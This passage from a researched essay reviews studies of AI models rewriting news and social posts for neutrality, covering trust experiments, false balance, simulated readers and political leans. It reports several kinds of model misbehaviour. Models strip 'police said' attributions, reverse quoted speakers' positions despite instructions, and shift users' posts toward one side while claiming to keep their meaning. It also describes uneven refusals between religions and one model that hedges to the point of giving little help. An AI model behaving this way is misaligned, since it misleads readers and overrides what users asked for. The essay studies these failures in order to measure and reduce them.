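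Some raters noticed such differences. Across all ten headlines in the experiment, conservative raters judged that the reframing edits had changed a factual claim in 38 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent for the word-level edits. Different raters judged each set, and the question was about facts, so a rater who noticed only a drop in certainty might have answered no.

The prompts may have encouraged the drop in certainty, because none of the rules that Feroz and Kunst describe protects it.

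Some hedging in this case would be fair. Anyone can read an executive order to see what it tells officials to do. But how employers will respond is a prediction, and calling the order a license to discriminate is a judgment that its supporters would reject. A fairer rewrite would state what the order does as fact and attribute the judgment to the columnist by name, so that readers could see which part is in dispute.

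### When doubt misleads

A hedge or sourcing phrase is right when a claim is disputed or rests on one party's word, as with "tenants say" in the eviction story. It misleads when the matter is settled, because readers will assume the reporter had a reason to hold back.

Applying such caution to a whole subject can mislead readers, as research on climate news shows. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural variation alone could explain it. Climate scientists were not nearly so evenly divided. The reporters had followed a professional rule of fairness by presenting both sides, but they gave readers a false idea of the evidence, a problem known as false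 balance.

Newspapers have largely given up the habit when covering climate change. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined newspaper coverage in five countries from 2005 to 2019 and found that about 90 percent of articles represented human-caused climate change accurately.

A neutralizing model could bring back false balance by rewording individual sentences, without adding a quotation from a skeptic. For example, changing "emissions from fossil fuels are heating the planet" to "emissions from fossil fuels are viewed by many scientists as heating the planet" suggests that other scientists have good reasons to disagree. The new sentence isn't false, since many scientists do hold that view, and it sounds more careful than the original.

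Entman's standard of balance, which calls for two or more interpretations to be equally salient, needs a limit. It suits a dispute over whether a rally is mainly about free speech or public order, because no measurement can settle that. Applying it to the cause of global warming would produce the coverage that Boykoff and Boykoff criticized.

Many sentences combine an established finding with a political opinion, as in "Fossil fuels are heating the planet, and a carbon tax is the only sensible response." A good edit would leave the first half alone and attribute the second to whoever holds it. A model that attributes the whole sentence to critics makes the science sound like a matter of opinion. Removing every hedge to make the text more direct causes the opposite problem, because the case for a carbon tax then reads as an established finding.

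To make this distinction, a model has to know the state of the evidence, and its knowledge may be out of date. If an audit published yesterday settled a years-long dispute, most of the model's training data will treat the matter as open. The model might then add "allegedly" to the one article that reports the answer. A safer rule is to add doubt only where the article contains a reason for it, such as a named person who disputes the claim or a statement that an investigation is still open. This rule would not correct a reporter who was too sure, but the model could flag the unsupported claim to an editor.

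### Claims that lose their source

The reverse error is stating a sourced claim as fact, as when "Police said the man reached for a gun" becomes "The man reached for a gun". Park and colleagues call this Claim Laundering, and it was far more common in their experiment than the loss of an actor or a cause. A judge model flagged it as unjustified in an average of 44.9 percent of the summaries and 34.0 percent of the stories.

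The exact rates are uncertain because the judges differed greatly in strictness. The comparison between summaries and stories is also uneven, because the judges had to count every source lost from a summary as unjustified but could excuse a loss in a story, where a first-person narrator may sometimes have good reason to leave out "police said". The program that counted sourcing phrases found fewer in the stories (0.28 per hundred words) than in the summaries (0.65).

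The summaries matter more for neutral rewriting, because the models had to stay close to the article. That constraint almost always preserved the actor, but it didn't reliably preserve the source of a claim. One likely reason is that a model told to shorten a text cuts words that add little information, and "police said" can seem to add little because the event described is the same without it.

The phrase "police said" can be the most important part of the sentence for readers. In a police shooting, the officers may be the only surviving witnesses, and they have an interest in how it is reported. The phrase lets readers take that into account, and it keeps the story accurate if the police account later changes. Suppose a video shows that the man was holding a phone. An article that attributed the claim about a gun to police correctly reported what they had said, while the rewrite stated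 the false claim as fact.

A single rewrite can make both errors. In a story about the shooting, a model might soften the claim by the family's lawyer that "the officer killed an unarmed man" to "the shooting is viewed by some as unjustified", and cut "police said" from the sentence about the gun. Each edit makes the text shorter or calmer, but together they make the family's claim sound doubtful and the police claim sound proved, even if the reporter gave them equal weight.

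## Whether readers find rewritten news fairer

A rewrite that softened only the charged words would leave the emphasis, actors, causes and certainty of a story alone. But it would achieve little if readers who thought the original unfair thought the same of the new version. One argument holds that this is what usually happens, so a rewrite that does win such readers over must be editorial:

1. Readers who find a story biased react to its frame more than to single words.
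2. Replacing single words therefore leaves their judgment unchanged.
3. An edit that does change their judgment must alter the frame.
4. Altering the frame is an editorial act.

If all four steps hold, any tool that makes news seem fairer to hostile readers must also be allowed to make editorial choices.

### Two experiments with MSNBC headlines

The best evidence comes from experiments in which Feroz and Kunst showed people o3-mini's rewrites of MSNBC opinion headlines. They registered their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterward. They started with 20 recent headlines, each with its teaser, and kept the ten that a separate group of 121 conservatives trusted least.

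In the first experiment, in April 2025, 176 Republicans read ten headlines, each shown at random in either its original or its word-level edited version. Participants rated each headline from 1 to 7 on how trustworthy it was, how fully it told the story and how willing they were to consider its perspective. At the end, they rated how biased each one was against conservatives, from 0 to 6.

The word-level edits had no significant effect on any of the four ratings. Trust rose by 0.05 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.17.

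In July, 176 conservatives and 172 liberals read the same ten headlines, this time with reframing edits. Conservatives trusted the rewritten headlines 0.37 points more (0.26 to 0.48) and rated them 0.34 points less biased. Liberals' trust also rose, by 0.16 points, although Feroz and Kunst had worried that liberals would find the new versions watered down.

These gains are modest. In the preliminary test, conservatives' average trust ratings for the ten headlines ranged from 3.38 to 4.01, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7. A gain of 0.37 points is therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical reader from mild distrust to roughly neutral. Feroz and Kunst also picked the headlines with the most room for improvement, so milder headlines would probably gain less.

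The confidence intervals for conservatives' trust in the two experiments do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But Feroz and Kunst did not randomly assign people to one kind of edit or the other. The two experiments used different participants and ran three months apart, so the comparison between them is less reliable than either result alone.

### Words, tone and missing viewpoints

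The first experiment supports the second premise, but only for very mild edits, because the prompt required each replacement word to be "STILL emotive". A conservative who resents reading that the president issued a "license to discriminate" has little reason to feel better about "a permission to discriminate". Stronger substitutions might have worked.

A separate group of 100 conservatives compared the headlines side by side and rated the originals at 63.1 out of 100 for anti-conservative bias and the word-level edits at 59.4. The difference was statistically significant, but readers normally see only one version of a headline.

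*Partisan language in a polarized world* (Walker, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) suggests that a few words can matter a good deal. In two experiments with 1,121 people, describing an event in language that suited a political agenda improved a speaker's reputation with their own side and drove the two sides' views of the event apart. The psychology news site PsyPost reports that the effect was strongest when participants knew little else about the event, and that more detail reduced it but did not remove it.

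Word choice should matter more in a headline than in a full article because a headline gives readers little detail. The lack of an effect in the first MSNBC experiment may therefore have more to do with which words o3-mini chose than with a general weakness of word-level edits.

The contrast between words and frames is also less sharp than the first premise implies, because a single word can frame an event. Changing "liberated" to "captured" replaces one word, but the event now reads as a conquest instead of a rescue. Readers may well react to the word for that reason. An edit probably matters if it changes what the text suggests about the event, however many words it replaces.

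*When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) varied emotional tone and framing separately in a full article. The article was a news report about local emergency managers who no longer counted on help from FEMA, the American federal disaster agency. ChatGPT and Grok rewrote it in either neutral or highly emotional language, and presented either both sides of the argument or only one. Each of the four versions went to 45 American readers, and another 45 read the original. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7.

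| Version | Biased | Trustworthy | Arguments favor one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.38 | 5.33 |
| Neutral tone, both sides | 4.80 | 5.27 | 5.27 |
| Neutral tone, one side | 5.02 | 5.20 | 5.42 |
| Emotional tone, both sides | 5.36 | 5.44 | 5.53 |
| Emotional tone, one side | 5.16 | 5.42 | 5.38 |

On average, emotional language raised perceived bias by 0.35 points, while leaving out one side raised it by only 0.01. The first premise implies the opposite, at least if framing means which viewpoints a story includes. But no two versions differed significantly in perceived bias after correction for multiple comparisons.

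The participants may not all have read carefully. They rated every version as both fairly biased and fairly trustworthy. Khatiwada and colleagues also discarded the written answers of 115 of the 225 participants because they were off topic, copied, incoherent, too short or apparently AI-generated, but kept the same people's ratings. Inattentive readers could have hidden real differences between the versions. The experiment used a single article, which the researchers chose partly because it was not too polarizing. It also had only 45 readers per version, which is too few to detect small effects.

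The last column still shows a risk in judging a rewrite by asking readers whether it seems fair. The models had removed an entire side of the argument, yet readers rated the result about as lopsided as the versions with both sides. Someone who has never heard the other view may not notice that it is missing.

Tone affected readers' feelings more clearly than their judgments. On a five-point scale for disgust, the original article scored 2.62 and both emotional versions scored 3.36. Softer language may therefore make the news less upsetting without making it seem much fairer.

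### Whether an effective edit has to alter the frame

The second MSNBC experiment supports the third premise. The edits that raised trust were the ones that altered the frame, and raters had also more often judged that these edits changed factual claims. But the reframing prompt both let the model restructure sentences and asked for a "conservative communication style", so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

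The experiment therefore tested how well a model can tailor a liberal headline to conservatives, which is different from making it neutral. Conservatives may have trusted the new headlines because they sounded fair, or because they sounded like something a conservative would write.

The liberal participants' trust ratings are some evidence against the second explanation. If the rewrites had merely swapped one side's language for the other's, liberals should have trusted them less, but they trusted them slightly more. To settle the question, researchers could make a third version of each headline, restructured for neutrality with no mention of conservatives, and randomly assign readers from both parties among the three versions.

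Feroz and Kunst also checked whether changes in meaning explained the gain in trust. They had raters score how similar each original was to its rewrite, added the average score to their statistical model, and found that the gain stayed the same. They concluded that changes in meaning were not the main cause.

This check is weaker than it sounds because each pair of headlines has one similarity score, which is the same whether a participant saw the original or the rewrite. Participants were randomly assigned to see one version or the other, so adding the score to the analysis could hardly have changed the estimated effect, even if changes in meaning had caused all of it. A better check would test whether trust rose most for the headlines whose meaning had changed most, but ten headlines are too few for a reliable answer.

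A larger experiment suggests that rewording climate news can make skeptics more receptive to it. *Using Generative AI to Increase Skeptics' Engagement with Climate Science* (Bago, Muller and Bonnefon, 2025) used the open model Llama 3 to reword headlines so that they would not contradict someone who thinks climate change isn't happening. The experiment showed 2,000 Americans a simulated social media feed with either the original or the reworded headlines. Rewording raised the share of climate headlines that skeptics upvoted by 11 percentage points, but did not significantly change the share upvoted by people who accept that humans cause global warming.

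The rewrites that worked best were those that made skeptics expect to agree with the article. Across headlines, the correlation between the change in expected agreement and the change in upvotes was 0.70. The examples suggest how Llama 3 achieved this:

| Original headline | What the rewrite drops | Llama 3's version |
|---|---|---|
| "Aircraft Turbulence is Worsening with Climate Change. Studying Birds Could Help" | The worsening of the turbulence, and its cause | "Birds May Hold the Key to Predicting Turbulent Skies" |
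| "The Foods that Reverse Climate Change" | The problem that the foods are supposed to solve | "Precision Agriculture and Gene-Editing: The Future of Food Production?" |
| "Climate Science is Sound. Satellite Timelapse Doesn't Disprove Sea Level Rise" | The defense of climate science | "Experts Say Satellite Images Alone Can't Detect Sea Level Rise" |

The third rewrite may be accurate, but it replaces the defense with a limitation of satellite images, which a skeptic could take as a reason for doubt.

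Before the main experiment, Bago and colleagues dropped 11 of 58 rewrites because they did not change how skeptics expected to react. A professional fact-checker then rejected 19 of the remaining 47 as not relevant or accurate enough. The standard was deliberately strict, but the 40 percent rejection rate suggests that rewrites that appeal to hostile readers often drift from the article. The other 28 show that an appealing headline can satisfy a fact-checker. Such a headline can still reframe the article, since one about birds and turbulence may be both accurate and relevant.

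These results make the third premise plausible for partisan readers, but they do not show that altering the frame is the only way to change a reader's judgment. Polishing the prose might also change it. Crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's neutral versions of Wikipedia passages to human editors' versions, possibly in part because GPT-4's versions read more smoothly.

In *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025) found hints of the same thing in news. They gave 11 articles, mostly about politics and social issues, to GPT-4o and asked it to act as an editor at a publishing company. They also had it write a new article on each topic. Six people then rated all the texts, without knowing which were which, on scales from −3 to 3 for racial, gender and political bias, tone and apparent factuality.

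Raters found the edited articles more factual than the originals, by an average of 0.30 points, and the articles GPT-4o wrote from scratch less factual, by 0.41. They also tended to find articles with a friendlier tone more factual. Kaeberlein and Alikhani suspect that politeness makes a claim more believable, which would help a false claim as much as a true one. If they are right, an edit can raise trust without changing the frame, and the third premise is too strong.

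Most ratings also moved toward the middle of the scale after editing. The median shift was 0.71 points to the right for left-leaning articles and 0.75 points to the left for right-leaning ones. But some of this would probably have happened even if GPT-4o had changed nothing. When a few people rate an article as extreme, the rating is usually extreme partly by chance, so a second rating tends to be closer to the middle. Of the ten such shifts calculated for the edited articles, only the one for left-leaning articles was statistically significant.

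Kaeberlein and Alikhani also warn that moving articles toward the middle can deprive minorities of a voice. On their scale for racial bias, an article that quotes the people it affects could score 3, while one that discusses immigration without considering the minorities involved would score 0. An edit that brings the first article down to 0 might look neutral but would cut those people out. This could happen, but the ratings provide little evidence that it did. Articles that began with a positive score for racial bias lost a median of only 0.125 points in editing, a change that could easily be due to chance.

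### When altering the frame is justified

The fourth premise depends on what "editorial" means. In everyday use, any decision about how to present a story is editorial, including a copy editor's repair of a misleading headline. In that sense the premise is true, but it gives no serious reason to object to rewriting. The argument is a serious objection only if "editorial" means that the evidence does not support the change, and in that sense the premise is false.

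Suppose a headline reads "City hides crime wave", but crime has fallen and the city has published the figures. "Crime falls in city" is a better headline, even though it completely changes the frame, and an editor can use the figures to justify the change. A model given only the headline has no such basis and may produce something like "Concerns grow over city's handling of crime", which sounds calmer but still wrongly suggests that crime is getting worse.

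The MSNBC headlines are harder to judge because they come from opinion pieces, where a hedge may be more accurate than a flat assertion. A headline that named the columnist as the source of the judgment, instead of using "viewed as", would also change the frame, but it would be fair. Feroz and Kunst did not test such a headline, though it might have raised conservatives' trust too.

Still, a fair headline for an opinion piece should show readers that an argument follows. A mild headline above a fierce column could disappoint the people it attracts. Bago and colleagues found mixed evidence of this when participants read in full one of the articles they had bookmarked. Skeptics seemed somewhat more likely to regret their choice if they had seen the reworded headlines. The rewording had no significant effect on how much people trusted the article itself.

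This defense of hedging applies less to straight news, since most of its sentences make checkable claims. Rewriting may also improve straight news less. Nobody has repeated the MSNBC experiments with factual reports, full articles, or a conservative outlet's headlines and liberal readers, so the size of the effect in ordinary news is unknown.

Higher trust is not always good, either. Feroz and Kunst did not select the headlines for accuracy, so the experiments cannot show whether conservatives were right to distrust the originals. Because the same technique could make readers more receptive to a false headline, Feroz and Kunst recommend rewriting only content that someone has already checked.

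Trust may also depend on readers not knowing about the rewrite. After the first round of ratings, Khatiwada and colleagues told participants that a language model had modified the article and showed them the original. When participants rated again, the reported average for trust fell by 0.26 points, although the paper's abstract describes a modest improvement. Either learning about the AI or seeing the original could have lowered their trust. Participants in the headline experiments judged the rewrites without this information, and their trust might not have lasted if they had received it.

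### Testing rewrites on simulated readers

Recruiting hundreds of people for every new prompt is slow and expensive, so a developer might use a language model to predict how readers will respond. Feroz and Kunst tested this by creating a simulated counterpart for each participant with complete data. The model received the person's age, gender, race and party, and their scores for media trust, cognitive flexibility and attachment to their political group. It then rated the same versions of the same headlines.

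The table shows how much the edits changed conservatives' ratings, in points, when o3-mini played the readers.

| Rating | Word-level edits: people | Word-level edits: simulated | Reframing edits: people | Reframing edits: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.37 | +0.54 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.50 |
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.34 | −0.96 |

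In the first experiment, the simulated readers responded clearly to edits that had no significant effect on people. Feroz and Kunst repeated the simulation with five more OpenAI models, and all five also wrongly predicted that the edits would work. A developer who relied on these predictions would have released a tool with no significant effect on its intended readers.

The models did better with the reframing edits, where they at least got the direction right for conservatives. But three of the six predicted a backlash among liberals that did not occur. All six also predicted that people strongly attached to their party would gain more trust in the rewritten headlines. Among real participants, this attachment made no detectable difference, and those with little trust in the media responded most.

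One likely reason for the errors is that the models gave too much weight to wording. Among the Republicans in the first experiment, familiarity with the topic had a large influence on trust. Participants whose familiarity was one standard deviation higher rated a headline 0.87 points more trustworthy. For the simulated readers, the difference was 0.03 points, even though the model had been given each participant's familiarity with each topic.

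GPT-5, the newest of the six, made the largest overestimates on three of the four ratings for the reframing edits, so the overestimates did not shrink as OpenAI's models improved. Models from other companies, or later ones, might predict readers' reactions better. Kaeberlein and Alikhani got similarly poor results from an existing bias-rating tool that uses a language model. When they adapted it to their own scales, it matched their human raters only 21 percent of the time on political lean and 18 percent on tone.

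## Whether the changes favour one political side

Suppose a model that rewrites political news shifts each article slightly on a scale from 0 (wholly against a policy) to 1 (wholly in favor). The shifts vary between articles, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If they go both ways equally often, they mostly cancel out, and the average shift is typically about 0.01 over a hundred articles and 0.001 over ten thousand. But if the model also adds 0.02 in favor every time, the average approaches 0.02 instead of 0 as it rewrites more articles. That lean is too small to notice in one article, but over ten thousand it is about twenty times as large as the 0.001 left by random variation.

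Rewriting errors do harm even when they favour no political side overall. A rewrite that wrongly clears a mayor misleads readers, even if the next one wrongly accuses a governor. Errors that consistently favour one side do further harm by pushing all of a tool's readers the same way.

A model can also shift texts consistently without leaning left or right. In a trial with 100 essay writers, Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy use of a language model led to a 70 percent change in the essays' stance, from for or against to neutral. A shift toward neutrality can still help one side. If most articles about a corrupt mayor are critical, making them all more neutral helps the mayor.

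### Users' posts on contested topics

The clearest evidence of a lean comes from social media posts, not news. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. They had the models improve old Twitter posts, or turn one-sentence arguments from the web into posts, on 13 topics. They instructed the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning" and used short requests such as "Improve the following post" or "Make the following post more engaging".

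To measure opinion, the researchers built five classifiers for each topic. Each one scores a text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) by comparing it with the average of human texts that favor the topic and the average of those that oppose it. The combined score put 87 percent of the human posts and 90 percent of the arguments on the correct side. The bias of an edit is the new score minus the old one. For example, one user wrote that trying to make the world better for everyone "makes me ugly", with the hashtag "#feminist". Llama 3.1 8B changed this to "makes me unapologetically beautiful", and the score for feminism rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

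The main analysis left out posts that changed sides, because users would probably refuse to publish them. Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted the remaining posts significantly on all six Twitter topics, against atheism and in favor of the other five, which included both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. The other models showed broadly similar patterns.

The edits could move posts to one side more often than to the other. The table shows the percentage of texts that switched sides in each direction for Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model tested.

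| Topic | Gemma: for to against | Gemma: against to for | gpt-5.6-luna: for to against | gpt-5.6-luna: against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4 | 56.7 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Gun control | 0.2 | 31.6 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.5 | 27.3 | 1.6 | 10.8 |
| Death penalty | 21.8 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
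| Hillary Clinton | 0.7 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Donald Trump | 7.9 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Both models' rewrites leaned toward the American left on feminism, climate change, gun control and the death penalty. The results on nuclear energy, and Gemma's on atheism, don't fit this pattern. Part of the reason for the pattern may be that making a post "more engaging" often makes it more enthusiastic about its subject, whether that is Trump or nuclear power. But that can't explain why both models changed so many arguments to oppose the death penalty.

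Some reversals were misunderstandings. One user mocked a report about melting ice with "SO ALARMING" and the hashtag "#climatechangehoax", and Ministral turned the post into an earnest call for climate action. A model that takes sarcasm literally will tend to favour the side being mocked. The scores are also rough. A post by someone who worried about ending up as a vicar counted as opposing atheism, and a livelier version counted as opposing it more strongly.

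The opinions the models stated only moderately predicted how they edited. Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked each model to write a statement about each topic, and the correlation between the opinion in that statement and the lean of the edits was 0.41. On atheism, the models wrote favorable statements but tended to edit posts in the opposite direction.

The experiment used users' posts, so its rates may not apply to news. Asking a model for a more engaging post pushes it toward stronger opinions, while asking for a neutral article does the opposite. A model asked for neutrality could still favour one side, for instance by softening one party's criticism more than the other's, but the experiment did not test that.

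### How a small lean can grow

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modeled what happens when people read each other's edited posts. In each round, a person's opinion is a weighted average of the opinion they started with, which has weight *λ*, and the opinions they see in other people's posts. An AI edits those posts first. In the simplest version, the edit pulls each opinion *x* toward a fixed point *ν*:

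*f(x) = m · x + (1 − m) · ν*

If everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is balanced, the long-run shift in average opinion is the shift from a single round of editing multiplied by

*(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))*

Suppose average opinion starts at 0.4, the AI pulls toward 0.6, *m* is 0.9 and *λ* is 0.2. One round of editing raises the average by 0.02. The multiplier is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.9, so the average eventually rises by about 0.057. The effect grows because each person moves a little toward the edited posts, then writes a post that the AI edits again.

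The researchers ran a more realistic version on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, using the edits they had measured from Gemma. When 60 percent of users had Gemma edit their posts about abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-round shift. Price (2026) describes an earlier version of the paper in *AI writing tools don't always preserve meaning*. That version covered only four models and gave a maximum of 9.2 times. In it, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was largely neutral, but in the later version the model reversed 30 percent of the posts against feminism and about 1 percent of those in favor.

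In the simulation, equations represent people, and those who use the AI accept every edit. The lean would also spread differently through news. If a tool rewrites articles but not readers' posts to each other, its lean reaches each reader repeatedly but doesn't feed back through those posts.

### One line in Grok's instructions

The lean can also come from the prompt. The social media platform X has a button that asks its model Grok to explain a post, and X has published the prompt the button uses. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran that prompt on 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok produced 1,170 one-sentence claims, and GPT-5.4 classified each as for, against or neutral.

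Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35 percent supported the post and 10 percent opposed it. Of its claims about pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4 percent opposed it. After allowing for repeated claims about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one.

They then removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time. One was to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective". "Based" is internet slang for stating an opinion without caring who objects. Although it included the words "remain objective", this guideline accounted for about 20 of the 24 points, and without it Grok showed no significant bias toward either side.

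The test covered one topic and posts from 2016, and Grok was adding context, not rewriting. But the prompts for neutral rewriting also contain lines that could bias the result, such as Feroz and Kunst's request for a conservative communication style. A publisher that changed such a line could change the political slant of every article it processes, and readers wouldn't see the prompt.

### Articles written from scratch

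In news, many of the opinions appear in quotations, so a model can favor a side by changing what people said. Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, had seven models write 10,850 news articles, each based on ten short interview statements about one of 31 political topics. Each statement came from an invented person and leaned clearly left or right. The mix ranged from one left-leaning statement and nine right-leaning ones to the reverse.

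GPT-4o then compared each person's quoted opinion with their original one. Depending on the model, 33 to 38 percent of the quotations put the speaker on the opposite side. In one article, a right-leaning speaker called Hannah was presented as supporting left-leaning policies. On a sample of 150 articles about immigration, GPT-4o's judgments agreed almost perfectly with those of two people.

The prompt told the models to use any quotations word for word. But it also cast each model as a reporter "who does not strive for neutral coverage" and allowed it to "rewrite statements to fit your stance". Yoo and Shin present the altered quotations as disobedience, and changing words inside quotation marks does break the rule. Still, a model allowed to rewrite statements will probably alter more of them than one that has to be neutral. Given these instructions, it is also unsurprising that only about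 11 percent of articles were neutral when the statements were evenly split.

Altering quotations is also different from favoring a side. From the published counts, it is possible to work out how often each model reversed speakers from each camp:

| Model | Left-leaning speakers reversed | Right-leaning speakers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | 23% | 45% |

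GPT-4o misrepresented about a third of the speakers in both camps. This is mostly noise in the sense described above, although no newspaper could tolerate it. In some of these cases, the model may have attributed one person's words to another. The DeepSeek model reversed the positions of right-leaning speakers about twice as often as those of left-leaning speakers, which is a clear lean. The other five models also reversed right-leaning speakers' positions somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant for one of them.

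As with the Twitter posts, the model's opinions did not closely match its output. When GPT-4o had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement, it chose the left-leaning one 98 percent of the time. Yet 49 percent of its articles leaned left and 47 percent leaned right, probably because the interviews it worked from were balanced overall.

A model has far more freedom when it writes an article from interviews than when it rewrites an existing one. It chooses the lead, the speakers and the conclusion, and there is no original article to compare with the result. The figures from *Fair or Framed?* therefore can't show how often a rewrite would alter a quotation. Park and colleagues found that summaries lost far fewer actors than free retellings did, so a model that has to follow an article closely may also alter fewer of its quotations. *Fair or Framed?* does show which side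 a model tends to favour when it has few constraints, and that an instruction to quote accurately does not guarantee accurate quotations.

### The same request about opposite sides

Readers can rarely establish a political lean from one rewritten article, because each of the model's choices may have an innocent explanation. For example, the model may add a caveat to a claim because the claim needs one. Readers can detect the lean only when the model adds caveats to one party's claims but not to similar claims by the other party.

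Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a test in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They drew up 50 pairs of subjects, one associated with the left and one with the right, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They made the same requests about both subjects in each pair, using templates such as "Argue that {entity} is {valence}", where the valence is good, bad, right or wrong. Five templates and four valences for each of the 50 pairs give 1,000 pairs of requests.

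In one case, when asked to criticize Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm, from the cover-up of abuse to political authoritarianism. When asked to criticize Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and instead criticized particular laws and extremist movements. In the first answer, the harm comes from the religion's own teachings and authorities, while in the second it comes mainly from governments and extremists.

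A judge model gives two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, it checks both answers together for unequal rhetoric, using a list of 38 techniques that includes hedging, burying information and leaving out who did something. For Helpfulness Consistency, it rates each answer separately on how directly and fully it does what the user asked. Phan and colleagues convert both scores into percentages, and higher is better.

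A model can do well on either score alone without being fair. If it hedges everything, it will use equal rhetoric about both sides but give useless answers. A model that argues enthusiastically for whatever the user wants will be helpful, but it may still use harsher rhetoric about one side than the other.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 48.6 | 24.4 |
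| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1 | 82.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5 | 95.1 |

Claude 3 Opus comes close to the cautious extreme: its rhetoric is fairly even, but it gives very little help. Prompting can have a similar effect. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the instructions on even-handedness that its maker, Anthropic, uses on its website, Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent, a drop that a check of rhetoric alone would have missed.

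The percentages measure how unequal the treatment is, not which side it favors, so a score of 38 percent doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 favors the left. The judge also records a direction for each pair.

### Training a model to be consistent

The last two rows of the table show results from Phan and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. Half asked how good or bad something was, and the model earned rewards for answering fully. The other half were open requests, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written two reference answers that seemed neutral, but one covertly favored the left and the other the right. A judge placed Qwen's answer on a scale between them, and answers at the midpoint earned the highest reward.

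To discourage hedging, the researchers multiplied this reward by a score for usefulness. At the midpoint, a useful answer earns 4 × 3 = 12 points and a vague one earns 4 × 1 = 4. A useful but slightly slanted answer earns 2 × 3 = 6, so the model is rewarded more for a slight slant than for a balanced but vague answer.

Training roughly tripled the model's Sentiment Consistency score, from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, with GPT-5.5 as judge. The improvement was smaller with stricter judges. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the score rose from 20.6 to 45.2 percent. On a separate test of whether the model helps both political sides equally, its score rose from 82 to 98 percent after training.

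None of this training involved rewriting news. A developer could apply the same method to pairs of articles, but would have to decide what counts as an equally fair rewrite of each, which is harder than comparing two answers to the same question.

### When the two sides differ in fact

The paired test assumes that the two subjects deserve similar treatment, which may not be true. One of the 50 pairs is systemic racism and rugged individualism. Systemic racism is largely a claim about how institutions work, which evidence can support or undermine, while rugged individualism is mostly an ideal. Showing that one is "bad" would require quite different evidence from showing that the other is, so a fair answer might well use different rhetoric for each.

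The problem can be more serious in news. Suppose a court convicts one party's treasurer of fraud, while an anonymous blog accuses the other party's treasurer without evidence. A model that has learned to describe both in the same tone could make the conviction sound less certain, the accusation sound more credible, or both. The result would be false balance, the same fault as in the old coverage of global warming.

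Phan and colleagues reply that bias lies in inconsistent standards, not in strong conclusions. Someone who hates all animals equally isn't biased against cats. By this reasoning, a model should require the same evidence before calling either treasurer a criminal, and it will describe them differently because the evidence differs. Their list of unfair techniques also includes false balance, so a judge following it should penalize a model that treats the rumor like the conviction. They add that the training targets only the contested gap between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, not consensus positions.

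This answers the objection well in principle, but the training only partly follows it. The reward is highest midway between two slanted answers, regardless of the evidence. Gemini's instructions forbade false claims in the reference answers, which helps, but two accurate answers can still leave out different facts, and the midpoint between them may not be the best account. Phan and colleagues concede that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position, and warn that if one reference answer is more slanted than the other, the trained model will learn a skewed idea of balance.

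The choice of pairs matters too. Obama and Reagan were both two-term presidents, so comparing them is reasonably fair, but few pairs match so well. An audit of a rewriting tool could avoid most of this problem by using two texts that report exactly the same facts and differ only in the party named. If the model then calls a Democratic treasurer's conviction "a setback" and a Republican's "a scandal", or the reverse, the facts can't justify the different wording.

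## How to detect a change of frame

The most direct way to detect a change of frame is to compare what readers of the original and readers of the rewrite conclude. A site that rewrites hundreds of articles a day can't do this for each one, so developers use quicker checks. Most of these measure something related to framing, such as shared vocabulary or factual agreement, and each misses some kinds of change.

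### Text similarity

One common check turns each text into a list of numbers and computes how closely the two lists match. For lists *a* and *b*, the cosine similarity is

*cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)*

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom corrects for their size, so that a long text doesn't score higher just for being long. The score runs from −1 to 1, and identical texts score 1.

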